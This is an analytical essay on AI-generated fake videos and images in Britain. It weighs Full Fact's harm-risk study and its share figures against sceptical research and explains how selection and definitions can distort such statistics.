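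Potential harm is worth taking seriously because a warning is only useful before the harm occurs. But predictions need to be checked, and meteorologists improved theirs by comparing them with the weather that followed. Cunliffe-Jones said that comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes was a goal for 2026. Until researchers do so, the 46 items are predictions from a model with no published record of accuracy.

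### Weaker defences

Full Fact believes false content is multiplying while the defences against it weaken. In *A system under strain* (2026), Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, writes that AI-made media is becoming cheaper, faster to produce and more convincing just as the big platforms have cut back on moderation and verification. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, and Full Fact described the future of the UK programme as uncertain. The programme directs people who come across a false post to an article about it. Without that link, many of the people who most needed the fact-check would never see it.

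Fact-checkers may also become scarcer. Full Fact (2025) warned that organisations like it around the world were under unprecedented pressure and that many might not survive. Full Fact lost its Google funding a few months later, which made the warning look reasonable.

Many people now ask chatbots whether doubtful posts are true. Full Fact noted in its review of 2025 that users of the social network X often reply to such posts by asking Grok, X's chatbot. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that when its staff asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, the models gave them misinformation. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published articles on the subject, so a published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A person who doubts an AI fake and asks a chatbot about it may end up more confident that it is real.

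These changes affect every kind of falsehood, but they strengthen the case about AI fakes in particular. Anyone can make a fake in minutes, which puts more pressure on a system that corrects claims one at a time. The person who made a fake video can make another while Full Fact's staff are still researching and reviewing their article about the first.

### Harmless fakes and public trust

Full Fact's case also covers the 48 items that were substantively false but unlikely to cause a specific harm. Each still adds to people's reasons for distrusting information, though Cunliffe-Jones calls the addition "tiny". Full Fact and Westminster nevertheless say that this broad disinformation effect could significantly affect society. Both claims can be true if there are enough fakes. A single video of a flag on scaffolding would hardly change anyone's view of the news, but someone who keeps discovering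 that they have been fooled by such videos may stop believing real footage too.

Morris thinks some people want this result. In his foreword to the June 2026 report, he writes that "confusion itself has become the strategy", and that the aim is to create so much uncertainty that trust in all information starts to break down. On this view, a fake serves that aim even when people see through it, because they learn that a convincing video may be false. A politician caught on camera can then more easily claim that the recording is AI-generated.

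Fakes whose content is broadly accurate could similarly damage trust, and the model may understate this harm. If a fact-checker classed the fake lecture in Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026) as narrowly inaccurate, it would count in the model as having no broad disinformation effect. Yet a viewer who later learned that Arendt never gave the lecture would have a reason to doubt the next piece of archive film they saw.

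YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of UK adults for Full Fact at the end of March 2026 and found that 80% were concerned about political misinformation. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Among those concerned, 48% (about 38% of all adults) said political misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year, 42% (about 34%) said it had affected their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27% (about 22%) said it had affected how likely they were to vote.

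If misinformation really has made more than a fifth of adults less likely to vote, that is a serious harm to democracy, even if no single video is dangerous. But the three questions were about political misinformation in general, which includes misleading statistics and old photographs with false captions. People are also not always good at explaining why they lost trust. In the same poll, 86% of people distrusted political parties to provide accurate information and only 9% trusted them. AI fakes are unlikely to explain much of that distrust.

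The poll is better evidence that people feel they can't tell what is real, and that feeling could change how they act. Cunliffe-Jones cites a 2020 paper by Michael Hameleers and colleagues that linked feeling "disinformed" with lower compliance with COVID-19 guidelines. If feeling disinformed caused the lower compliance, a steady supply of trivial fakes could eventually damage people's health by making them less willing to believe real warnings.

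## The case that alarm about AI fakes is overstated

The main sceptics about AI fakes are the media researcher Felix Simon, the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. About a year after ChatGPT's release, they argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". They considered the worries that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to individuals. They judged all three speculative and expected modest effects at best. The first two worries matter most here because Full Fact mostly writes about fakes that people post publicly.

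The elections of 2024 seemed to prove the sceptics right, and Full Fact itself found few deepfakes gaining traction that year. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that politicians' own willingness to lie had mattered far more than AI in those elections. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that AI had not caused a catastrophe in 2024 but warned that this "should not be mistaken for stability".

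Altay published two more articles in 2026, one with Mercier, his former doctoral supervisor. These papers draw on a lot of other people's research, but they come from one small group, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

### Demand and attention

AI increases the supply of false stories, but a false story has no effect until somebody sees it. People will only consume more of them if false stories were scarce before, or if people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find. Simon, Altay and Mercier saw no evidence of either. False content was already plentiful and free, most of it went unnoticed, and anyone who wanted a story blaming vaccines for an illness could find one. People's time is limited, so a new fake has to compete with older fakes, and with football and cat videos. The researchers therefore expected a large increase in supply to make little difference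 to how much false content people see.

Simon and Altay made this argument again in 2025, saying it would hold even if people used AI only to produce misinformation. They argued that the content would still have to reach people, hold their attention and persuade them, and they thought most of it would reach no one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, arguing that AI lowers the cost of creating misinformation but not the cost of distributing it.

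Attention is limited, but whether existing falsehoods already satisfy demand is an empirical question, and the answer may change from one day to the next. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information is available. Full Fact (2026) describes this situation in *A system under strain*. After an attack or at the start of a riot, people urgently want an explanation before the police or journalists can give one. False claims about the Southport suspect's identity spread widely in that gap. When demand jumps within hours, someone who can produce a plausible video in minutes has an advantage they wouldn't have on an ordinary day.

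The argument about distribution also looks weaker than it did, because social media platforms recommend videos to people who have never heard of the account that posted them, and sometimes pay the creator. Full Fact cites Bandar Apna Dost, a YouTube channel of AI-generated content with more than two billion views and estimated earnings of $4 million a year. It also cites a BBC investigation into AI fakes about the war with Iran that together drew hundreds of millions of views.

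These figures show that AI content can win attention, but not that people now see more falsehood in total. Someone looking for dramatic war footage in 2022 might have watched an old clip with a false caption, or a scene from a video game. Refuting the sceptics would take evidence about what viewers would have watched without the AI fake, and research on AI misinformation was still at an early stage when *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) surveyed it. Full Fact's growing count of AI fakes is therefore compatible with the argument about demand, since AI clips may have replaced older kinds of fake.

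### Cheap fakes were already good enough

Forgers could alter photographs convincingly with Photoshop long before generative AI, but many just cropped a picture, slowed down a video, wrote a false caption or lied. Simon, Altay and Mercier conclude that a lack of realism never held misinformation back. People accept a claim because it suits their existing views or comes from someone they trust, so a more realistic picture adds little. Simon and Altay argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC would have much more impact than a high-quality video from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

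The 2023 paper also includes a rough calculation. Because people consume far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news before the balance shifted towards falsehood. For example, someone who reads 100 reliable stories for every false one might read ten more reliable stories if AI made reliable news 10% more appealing. For her to read ten more false stories as well, misinformation would have to become 1,000% more appealing.

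This calculation measures the balance between true and false information, not harm. Ten extra accurate articles would not help a pensioner who has lost her savings to a deepfake. Simon and Altay have also changed their view of who gains from AI. In 2023, they and Mercier stressed that it could also improve reliable news. By 2025, Simon and Altay assumed that cheap, high-quality production would help the makers of misinformation more, because news organisations have reputations to lose.

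The comparison with Photoshop has held up least well. Altering a photograph well took some skill, and faking a video of someone speaking took much more. The AI tools that Simon, Altay and Mercier named in 2023 made only text, images and audio, but AI tools can now make realistic video too. In a footnote, Simon and Altay acknowledge that when a convincing deepfake takes minutes instead of days, propagandists may see little reason to use crude fakes. They call it an open empirical question whether the extra realism will persuade more people or make them suspicious because the result looks too polished.

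The sceptics were also writing when fact-checkers struggled more with crude manipulation than with deepfakes, which was still largely true in 2024. *Seeing is believing?* (Anstead and Cammaerts, 2025) examines 402 examples of visual misinformation from election campaigns in four countries, gathered with dummy social media accounts that followed prominent left-wing or right-wing users. Cropped, edited or mislabelled pictures and videos outnumbered AI content in Britain, France and Belgium, but AI content was in the majority in the United States. Full Fact saw its surge in AI fakes in 2025.

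Simon and Altay are right that AI can hardly make an anonymous account trustworthy, so their argument about trusted sources holds for a clip of strangers at a building site. It fails for a deepfake of a popular television doctor, because AI can copy the face and voice of someone people already trust. Impersonation doesn't always need AI. In 2025 Full Fact checked a fake Guardian article that claimed to be by Yvette Cooper, then the Home Secretary, which a forger could have produced with ordinary software. But a video of a real doctor recommending a supplement used to be much harder to fake.

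Anstead and Cammaerts object to the whole debate about realism. They describe an AI-generated image of Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab, which probably nobody took for a photograph but which still expressed a view about politics, race and sexuality that sympathisers could recognise and rally around. Sceptics can agree that realism isn't what makes a fake effective, but if Anstead and Cammaerts are right, an unconvincing fake may still do harm. The harm-risk model would tend not to capture this effect, because most of the harms it covers depend on somebody believing the claim. However, just over half of the British examples were broadly satirical, including a deepfake of Nigel Farage playing the computer game Minecraft, and many of those were probably just jokes.

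### Who sees false content

According to the sceptics, most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and see very little misinformation. A small, vocal group consumes most of it. People in this group tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they seek out false stories. For example, people who already dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that criticise them. Another false story therefore changes few minds, because most of the people who see it already agree with it.

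Altay extended this argument in *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (2026). He says in the abstract that people are less gullible than others assume and that misinformation often reflects deeper social and political problems instead of causing them. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) apply this to behaviour. They accept that misinformation shapes the specific form of a mistaken belief, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but say it doesn't follow that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. They point to polarisation and widespread mistrust as the underlying problems.

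The studies that the 2023 paper cites for low exposure date from 2019 to 2022, before realistic AI video. Simon and Altay's 2025 essay adds a 2024 review by Ceren Budak and colleagues, who again found low exposure to false and inflammatory content outside a narrow fringe. This is good evidence about the internet at the time, but it may be a poorer guide to people who get their news from social media feeds. Full Fact cites Reuters Institute research showing that 39% of people aged 18 to 24 used social media as their main source of news in 2026, up from 21% in 2015. More of them paid attention to individual news creators (51%) than to traditional news brands (39%). Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told Cooke (2026) that millions of people now report encountering AI-generated political content, often repeatedly.

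Simon and Altay don't think news creators are a sign of collapse. They point to HugoDécrypte, France's biggest news influencer, who produces high-quality coverage and would lose his audience if a competitor caught him using AI to mislead. This argument is persuasive for creators with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous Facebook page can close and reopen under another name.

People can also come across misinformation while trying to avoid it. In August 2025 Full Fact's staff took screenshots from misleading videos they had already checked and searched for them with Google Lens, a kind of search that fact-checkers recommend. For at least ten clips, Google's AI summaries failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or repeated false claims about it. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set chatbots' mistakes aside because newer models made fewer of them and the researchers saw no clear way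 for such mistakes to become a significant risk to society. That omission matters more now that, according to Full Fact, 54% of UK adults use AI tools, especially as the study of 112 items included false statements by chatbots.

Even if the sceptics are right about the average person, a small audience can be dangerous. Under the harm-risk model, one believer is sometimes enough to cause harm, and people who seek out false stories because they already agree with them may be the most likely to act. Altay and Mercier's own distinction helps explain why. A rumour about migrants may not create anyone's hostility, but its "specific form" can give hostile people a building to attack and a reason to attack it immediately. Calling misinformation a symptom explains why it finds an audience, but doesn't show that it is harmless.

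### Repetition

Full Fact relies heavily on the idea that many similar fakes can have an effect that a single one would not. Simon and Altay accept that repetition makes claims more believable in experiments, but they doubt that the effect is as strong outside them. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more but made Democrats believe them less. The effect also disappears when people distrust the source or think they are in a low-quality information environment. When researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, the adverts had minimal effect.

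The advertising trial is impressive, but viewers know that a political advert is trying to persuade them, whereas a clip of a woman in a niqab shouting at the police looks like something a passer-by happened to film. The result for Republicans is also fairly worrying, given Full Fact's fear that repeated fakes will increase hostility among people sympathetic to their message.

Repetition could mislead even someone who doubts every clip. Suppose she sees ten videos of Muslim women making outrageous demands and thinks each has only a 20% chance of being real. If she treats them as independent, she should conclude that there is an 89% chance that at least one is real, and so that this sort of thing does happen. But treating them as independent is a mistake, because one person may have generated all ten in an afternoon. A run of similar clips was better evidence before AI, when each was much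 harder to stage.

She might instead learn that such clips are usually fake and ignore them, as the sceptics would expect. But she may then start to doubt genuine footage too. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of experiments with more than 194,000 participants across 40 countries, in which people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If AI fakes make people warier still, fewer will believe accurate reporting.

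Simon, Altay and Mercier give two reasons not to blame AI for this. First, politicians were dismissing real evidence as fake before generative AI, as when Trump questioned the "Access Hollywood" tape, and whether such denials work depends mostly on partisanship and existing trust in the politician. Second, exaggerated warnings about AI may reduce trust in accurate news. Some of the distrust in Full Fact's YouGov poll could therefore come from hearing about AI fakes rather than seeing them. The poll can't separate the two, so it doesn't clearly support either Full Fact or its critics.

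### Misused facts and invented ones

Full Fact itself provides some of the best evidence for the sceptical view, because it documents ways of misleading people that don't require AI. Its June 2026 report says that misleading use of genuine information is more common in its work than outright fabrication. Politicians and others quote a real statistic without saying what period it covers, treat a partial figure as final, or present a correlation as a cause. In April 2026 Full Fact examined local election leaflets and found a chart or graphic in more than 50. At least 14 made claims about how people would vote locally without reliable evidence, or were otherwise misleading. Some used national polls to show that a rival "can't win here". The examples came from all the major parties.

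Misused facts can also do more damage than false claims. Researchers writing in Scientific American say their study of Covid vaccine hesitancy in the US found that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination had nearly 50 times as much impact as content fact-checkers had flagged as false. Much of the coverage came from reputable outlets such as the Chicago Tribune. An accurate report of a death after vaccination can still leave readers with a badly exaggerated idea of the risk.

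The same researchers say misinformation is much more common and more influential if the definition includes misleading headlines and politicians' statements. So the finding that most people see very little of it holds only for a narrow definition, roughly what people used to call "fake news". The finding is still relevant to AI fakes, which mostly fit that definition, but it doesn't show that people are generally well informed.

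Despite the growth in AI fakes, Full Fact's staff still put misused facts ahead of fabrication in June 2026, months after they had counted at least 27 fact-checks with suspected AI involvement in a single month. October's figure of "nearly a quarter" is consistent with that, since more than three quarters of the charity's fact-checks were about something else. But Full Fact gives no numbers for the comparison, which describes claims its staff chose to check.

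The two kinds of falsehood also reinforce each other. Full Fact describes how people have used claims about particular arrests to support a broader story of "two-tier policing", in which the police treat some groups more leniently than others. Anyone using genuine footage to spread this story has to wait for a suitable arrest and leave out the context. With AI they can generate footage of an arrest, as someone did with the supermarket clips Full Fact checked in August 2026. A viewer who has already seen real but misleading examples has less reason to question an invented one.

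### The 66 items with little or no potential for harm

The sceptics can also point to the main result of Full Fact and Westminster's study, since it means that 58.9% of the items had very limited potential for harm or none. Full Fact can't reply that repetition makes these items more harmful, because the researchers had already counted cumulative effects when they judged each item.

Most of the AI fakes in the sample (58.9%) were fairly harmless, which is a good reason not to treat every AI fake as a threat. But that figure is much weaker evidence about whether people should worry about the remaining 46 items, just as fraud is a serious problem even though most scam emails fool nobody.

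### Elections, scams and riots

Simon and Altay's 2025 essay is about elections in democracies, and the 2023 paper relies mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with strong news media. Neither says that governments should do nothing about AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier worry that alarm about misinformation will distract people from scams, identity theft and sexual images made without consent, so they would probably largely agree with Full Fact about a deepfake doctor who sells useless pills.

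They would disagree much more about the 39 outcomes that could affect a large part of society, particularly changes in political attitudes and climate policy. Those harms generally require changing many people's minds, and the sceptics have strong evidence that this is difficult. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In 2024, Mercier told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that attempts at mass persuasion almost never change public opinion much. More realistic fakes may make persuasion easier, but it would still be difficult.

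The sceptical argument fits social unrest less well, because a riot can start with a few hundred people who were already angry. In *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), Irene Pasquetto and colleagues recommend that researchers study when and how misinformation affects society instead of arguing about whether it does. For AI fakes, that means treating a rumour after a stabbing differently from a flattering picture of a politician with a dog, even if the same software produced both.

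## What the two headline figures measure

Full Fact's "nearly a quarter" is a share of the claims its staff chose to check, so it doesn't measure how common AI fakes are among everything people see. Suppose someone scrolls past 1,000 posts in a week. Five are AI fakes, 15 are false in other ways, and the other 980 are accurate or make no factual claim. If a charity checked only the 20 false posts, AI fakes would make up a quarter of its fact-checks but only 0.5% of the posts that person saw.

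Fact-checkers don't check every falsehood, so the figure of nearly a quarter doesn't show what share of false posts are AI fakes. That share could be higher or lower, depending on how staff choose what to check.

### How selection changes the share

Several of Full Fact's criteria probably favour AI fakes. Staff look for claims that are going viral, and many people make AI content to go viral. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, collects monthly figures from a network of European fact-checkers. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) describes videos of people and animals saving babies from danger, which their makers post to earn money from engagement. Readers are also more likely to ask a fact-checker about a strange video than about a dull article that a chatbot wrote.

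The count also depends on whether staff can check a claim. A researcher can point to garbled lettering and merging limbs in a clip, but she may find nothing comparable in a cloned voice on a crackly recording. If she can't reach a conclusion, there may be no article to count. Published fact-checks therefore probably overrepresent clumsy fakes.

Other factors reduce the share. Full Fact considers whether a claim is new, so the twentieth version of a fake may not get a separate article. 404 Media's *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector* argues that research based on fact-checks undercounts AI fakes, because making one is much easier than checking one. If the number of AI fakes doubled while the number of fact-checkers stayed the same, most of the extra fakes would never appear in the figures.

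EDMO's report for October 2025 somewhat supports the idea of an undercount. AI content featured in 12% of the network's articles that month, but in three of the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU. Those three were scenes of destruction from Hurricane Melissa, videos of the theft at the Louvre, and a picture of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in platform shoes. Pictures like these need no translation, so they cross borders more easily than a misquoted statistic about one country's hospitals. Four stories are far too few for an estimate, but they show that AI content can make up a small share of articles and still reach a large share of the audience.

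### Money from Meta and Google

Meta's payments depend on how much checking Full Fact does, so the charity can earn money by checking an AI video on Facebook, but not by checking a minister's mistake in a radio interview unless somebody posts it there. This probably makes the AI share somewhat higher than it would be if Full Fact relied only on donations. The effect may be small, since most of the charity's income comes from elsewhere and staff would surely want to check many of the same viral videos anyway.

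The programme's future could affect the share more. In 2025 Full Fact reported that it had already checked 17 false or misleading claims about politicians that year, and warned that this part of its online work faced an uncertain future. If Meta stopped paying, Full Fact might check fewer Facebook posts, and the AI share of its work might drop even if the number of AI fakes on Facebook had risen.

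Google's funding was less directly connected to the choice of claims. Full Fact's *Artificial intelligence* page says a company, evidently Google, helped Full Fact build AI tools for fact-checking. But Full Fact cut jobs after that funding ended, so if "now" means 2026, a smaller team produced the fact-checks behind the October 2026 figure.

It isn't clear which fact-checks the smaller team stopped doing. Staff may have kept the quick ones, which would raise the AI share, because a video with an obvious AI watermark usually takes less work to check than a disputed claim about public spending. Or they may have protected their checks on politicians, the charity's original purpose, and checked fewer Facebook clips, which would lower it. Full Fact could settle the question by publishing the number of fact-checks of each kind before and after the cuts.

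### How the share can rise without any more fakes

The AI share can rise even when the number of fact-checks about AI fakes stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that Full Fact publishes 110 fact-checks in two months, roughly its 2025 rate, and 27 of them (24.5%) concern AI fakes. Over the next two months it again publishes 27 about AI fakes, but staff shortages cut the number about everything else from 83 to 60. The AI share rises to 31% (27 of 87), and anyone who saw only the percentages would think AI fakes had become more of a problem.

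Similarly, the share of articles from EDMO's network that were about AI content rose from 12% in October 2025 to 15% in June 2026 because the network published 361 fewer articles on other subjects. It published 210 articles about AI content out of 1,722 in October, and EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports 210 out of 1,361 in June.

Part of that fall may be due to a change in which organisations contributed. There were thirty-two in each month, but five of the October contributors, including the German news agency dpa, didn't contribute in June, and five others did. If dpa publishes many fact-checks that don't involve AI, its absence alone could have raised the share.

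A single popular kind of fake can also change the figure. EDMO's June share was four percentage points higher than May's, which EDMO thought was probably due to a craze for AI-generated "fan cams", clips of supposed World Cup supporters that were often sexualised. Four points of June's total is about 54 articles, fewer than two for each organisation. The fan cams did add to the number of AI fakes, but an increase that depends on a football tournament may not last.

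Full Fact is much smaller than the network, so a craze could distort its figures more. It averaged 54 fact-checks a month in 2025. If 13 of the 54 in a month were about AI fakes, the share would be 24%. If five of those 13 were about near-identical clips of police officers tackling thieves, leaving them out would reduce the share to 8 out of 49, or 16%. A flood of claims about personal freedoms helped push up Full Fact's count of suspected AI cases in October 2025 and may have had this kind of effect.

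The count also depends on what Full Fact means by AI involvement. Suppose that, of the 27 AI cases among 110 fact-checks, 20 were entirely AI-generated, four were real photographs with an AI-altered detail, and in three the researcher suspected AI but couldn't confirm it. The share could be 18%, 22% or 24.5%, depending on which of these groups the definition included. A team that moved from the strictest definition to the loosest would report a rise of more than six points without finding any more fakes. Mistakes in identifying AI content could also change the figure.

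The number of articles can also differ from the number of fakes. Full Fact investigated what it called a "spate" of posts that had "flooded Facebook", which paired AI pictures of politicians with invented heart-warming stories. If the charity included this investigation in its figure, it could have counted it as one piece of work. In EDMO's network, the same video may be counted several times because fact-checkers in different countries each write an article about it.

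The "nearly a quarter" figure is still a useful description of how Full Fact's staff spend their effort. AI fakes have probably become more common online too, since they have come to fill so much of that work. Full Fact makes a broader claim when it calls AI-generated content "a fast-growing share of everything fact checkers investigate", because this is about fact-checkers in general and about change over time.

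### What other fact-checkers have counted

EDMO's monthly figures are the best available test of that claim. EDMO told the EESC, an EU advisory body, in an interview that it sends a monthly questionnaire to the fact-checking organisations in its network, which then numbered 55, and analyses the replies. The denominator is all the fact-checking articles published that month by the organisations that replied, which are in the EU and Norway and do not include Full Fact.

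| Month | Articles about AI content | All fact-checking articles | AI share | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 12% | 32 |
| December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 16% | 38 |
| June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15% | 32 |
| July 2026 | 253 | 1,397 | 18% | 30 |
| September 2026 | 235 | 1,525 | 15% | 35 |

October's 12% was a record when EDMO published it, and EDMO expected the share to keep rising. It did at first, and EDMO (2026) published a brief announcing another record for December. The brief's English edition, *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (EDMO, 2026), drew on 38 organisations.

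The pattern was less regular in 2026. The share was only about 11% in May, then recovered in June. It was 18% in July, according to Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026). EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) records a drop in August and a return to 15% in September.

"Fast-growing" is therefore a fair description of late 2025 but doubtful for the following nine months. The AI share was slightly lower in September 2026 than in December 2025, and there were fewer AI articles. AI fakes may have stopped increasing in Europe, or they may have kept increasing while fact-checkers had no more time to spend on them or found them too familiar to be worth another article. Other news also affects the share. In August, claims about the migration crisis in Ceuta, the Spanish city on the North African coast, pushed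 immigration up to about 22% of the network's articles, which left less room for everything else.

Full Fact's "nearly a quarter" can reasonably be compared with EDMO's 15%, but the exact gap between them is unreliable. Both are shares of published fact-checks, and both depend on fact-checkers' judgement about what involves AI. British social media may contain a higher proportion of AI fakes than social media in the rest of Europe, perhaps because so many people make them in English. But Full Fact is one organisation with its own mix of politics and online hoaxes, while EDMO's figure is an average that probably includes some members well above a quarter and others close to zero. The definitions may also differ. Even EDMO's own wording varies, from articles that "addressed" the use of AI in October 2025 to cases that "used this manipulation strategy" in September 2026.

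A higher figure comes from ImageWhisperer, a website that compiles fact-checked claims from around the world. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) counts AI involvement in 1,229 of 3,876 claims (32%) between 1 January and 22 July 2026. This is weak evidence, because another version of the report, on what appears to be a test copy of the website, stops at 1 June and gives the same two totals. Either the site added no claims in seven weeks, or at least one of the date ranges is wrong.

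The site's figures also vary widely. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 94 AI-involved claims out of 379 for May, or 25%. It adds that the total had fallen by 56% since the previous period and the number involving AI by 68%, which implies an earlier AI share of about 34%. Such large changes in a month probably have more to do with what the site collected than with what people posted. It would therefore be unwise to treat the May figure as confirmation of Full Fact's, even though the two are similar.

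ImageWhisperer also rates 41% of its claims four or five out of five for severity. The similarity to Full Fact and Westminster's 41.1% is a coincidence, because the website's figure uses a different scale and covers claims of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

Researchers have also used samples selected by the public. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) used notes in which X users had identified posts as containing AI-generated media. The number rose between December 2022 and September 2023, with a first spike in March 2023 after the release of a new version of the image generator Midjourney. Most of the media was not political. The notes reflect the priorities of users rather than those of a professional newsroom, and they leave out fakes that nobody noticed. The data are also too old to be of much use for studying realistic AI video.

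### What the 112 items can represent

The harm study has a clearer denominator, since its 41.1% is simply 46 out of 112. The difficulty is knowing what the 112 items represent. If Full Fact and Westminster had drawn them at random from all the AI fakes that circulated in the UK during the study period, standard statistics would give a margin of error. For a proportion p in a random sample of n items, the 95% range is approximately:

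p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.411 and n at 112, the interval is 0.411 plus or minus 0.091, or roughly 32% to 50%. The range is wide because 112 is a fairly small sample, but it would still be narrow enough to show that fakes with a potential for harm were neither rare nor an overwhelming majority.

No such range applies if somebody chose the items by hand, because the formula accounts only for chance variation in random samples. Nobody has a complete list of AI fakes to sample from, and the study's wording suggests a deliberate choice. Full Fact and Westminster describe their snapshot as covering "different types" of content and "showing some, but not all, of the potential effects". Researchers who want variety will tend to overrepresent rare types.

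The sample is also so small that it is probably a selection even of the AI fakes Full Fact had already found. Its 112 items over 15 months average between seven and eight a month, whereas Full Fact suspected AI in at least 27 of the fact-checks it published in October 2025 alone.

Selection of this kind can greatly change the result. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI fakes (10%) could cause a specific harm. Fact-checkers look out for dangerous claims, so they might pick up 6% of those fakes and 1% of the other 9,000. Of the 150 fakes they collected, 60 (40%) would be potentially harmful. That is almost the same percentage as Full Fact and Westminster reported, although the true figure in this example is 10%.

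The figure could also be an underestimate. Fraudsters can target adverts at pensioners, so fact-checkers may never see them, and people can share fake recordings in private WhatsApp groups. If the most dangerous fakes spread this way, a collection gathered mainly from public posts will contain too few of them. An overestimate seems more likely, at least if the items came mainly from fact-checkers' files, because Full Fact prioritises harmful claims.

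The 41.1% figure also gives every item equal weight, however many people saw it. If the 46 items with potential for harm had 50,000 views each and the other 66 had 500,000 each, the potentially harmful items would account for about 7% of all views. If the view counts were reversed, they would account for about 87%. Both versions are compatible with a total in the tens of millions, so readers can infer very little from the study's percentage about how much of what people watched was potentially harmful.

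A hand-picked sample can still support some of the study's conclusions. One good example is enough to show that an AI fake can have a substantive potential for harm, and 46 examples across eight fields are enough to show that the problem isn't confined to scams or elections. But the sample can't show that two in five AI fakes in Britain are dangerous. It also can't show that more people are seeing such content "than ever before", because all the items come from one period. That claim may well be true, but it needs evidence about earlier years.

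### Why a quarter of 41% is not a tenth

The 41.1% probably doesn't describe the same AI fakes that make up the quarter, so multiplying the two results (0.25 × 0.411 = 0.103) probably doesn't show that about a tenth of Full Fact's work concerns AI fakes that could hurt someone.

The study's items date from no later than March 2026, while "nearly a quarter" is the figure for October 2026, at least six months later, and AI tools and the news changed in between. The study also includes chatbots' false statements, which Full Fact may or may not count in its AI share. Researchers who wanted a varied set of examples would not have tried to match the mix of cases in Full Fact's everyday work.

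In the invented example of 110 fact-checks, 27 were about AI fakes. Dangerous AI fakes would make up 4.5% of the total if five of those 27 had a potential for harm, and 18% if 20 did. Full Fact could calculate the figure for a real period by putting every fact-check about an AI fake through the harm-risk model, because it has both the fact-checks and the questionnaire. The result would still be a share of fact-checks, and would not measure how many dangerous fakes an ordinary person sees.

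### Asking people what they have seen

In a poll by the think tank Demos, 30% of voters recalled seeing political deepfakes. That figure is a share of people, while Full Fact's quarter is a share of fact-checks, so the poll can't confirm or contradict it, even though the two numbers are close. Surveying the audience in this way also doesn't show how prevalent deepfakes are, because the poll counts someone who saw one deepfake of Nigel Farage playing a computer game the same as someone who sees ten deepfakes a day. If every voter saw one deepfake a year, an accurate poll could report 100% exposure even though deepfakes were a minute fraction of what people saw.

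Memory is another problem. A voter who believed a deepfake won't report having seen one, so a poll is most likely to miss the most successful fakes. Others will remember a real but surprising clip as a deepfake, or will have seen a deepfake only in a news report that explained it was fake. Hardly anyone in YouGov's poll for Full Fact found it very easy to spot an AI video, which is a good reason to doubt everyone's recollections. Some of these errors lower the reported figure and others raise it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

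Demos's result at least suggests that people other than fact-checkers and journalists now come across political deepfakes. But it covers only deepfakes about politics, so it leaves out most of the fakes in Full Fact's recent work, such as invented women in niqabs and imaginary flags on scaffolding.

Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) used a survey because they had found little recent evidence on the prevalence or effects of deepfakes, and much of what existed predated improvements in the technology. Measuring prevalence directly would be harder and more expensive. Researchers would have to recruit a representative group of people, record what appeared in their feeds, and check a random selection of the posts, including ordinary ones that fact-checkers would not normally open. They could then report AI fakes as a share of posts seen and compare one year with the next. Fact-checkers' monthly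 counts are much cheaper, and would become more useful if each organisation kept to one definition of AI involvement and published the number of AI cases beside the total.

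## Whether potential harm becomes real harm, and whether AI adds to it

Full Fact and Westminster judged that 46 AI fakes had a substantive potential for harm. They left open whether any of those fakes hurt somebody, and whether AI made them more dangerous than the same falsehoods would have been as a typed rumour or an old photograph with a false caption. The two questions can have different answers. A scam can ruin its victims even if AI contributed little to it, and a very realistic deepfake can fool a million people who then don't act on it.

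### How far anyone has tested the forecasts

The best evidence that the harm-risk model can tell dangerous claims from harmless ones comes from the African cases Cunliffe-Jones used to build it. His *Database guide* explains that he recorded observed and potential consequences separately for each of the 250 claims.

Reporters can check harm that has already happened by contacting the person affected, which they can't do for abuse that a video might cause in the future. For example, Cunliffe-Jones cites a 2019 AFP fact-check about a Zambian farmer who was "greatly distressed" by posts that falsely identified him as a victim of violence in South Africa.

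However, the 250 cases can't test the model, because Cunliffe-Jones derived it from them. Any rule derived this way will fit its original cases, partly because of coincidences in them. A test needs new claims, with ratings fixed before the outcome is known.

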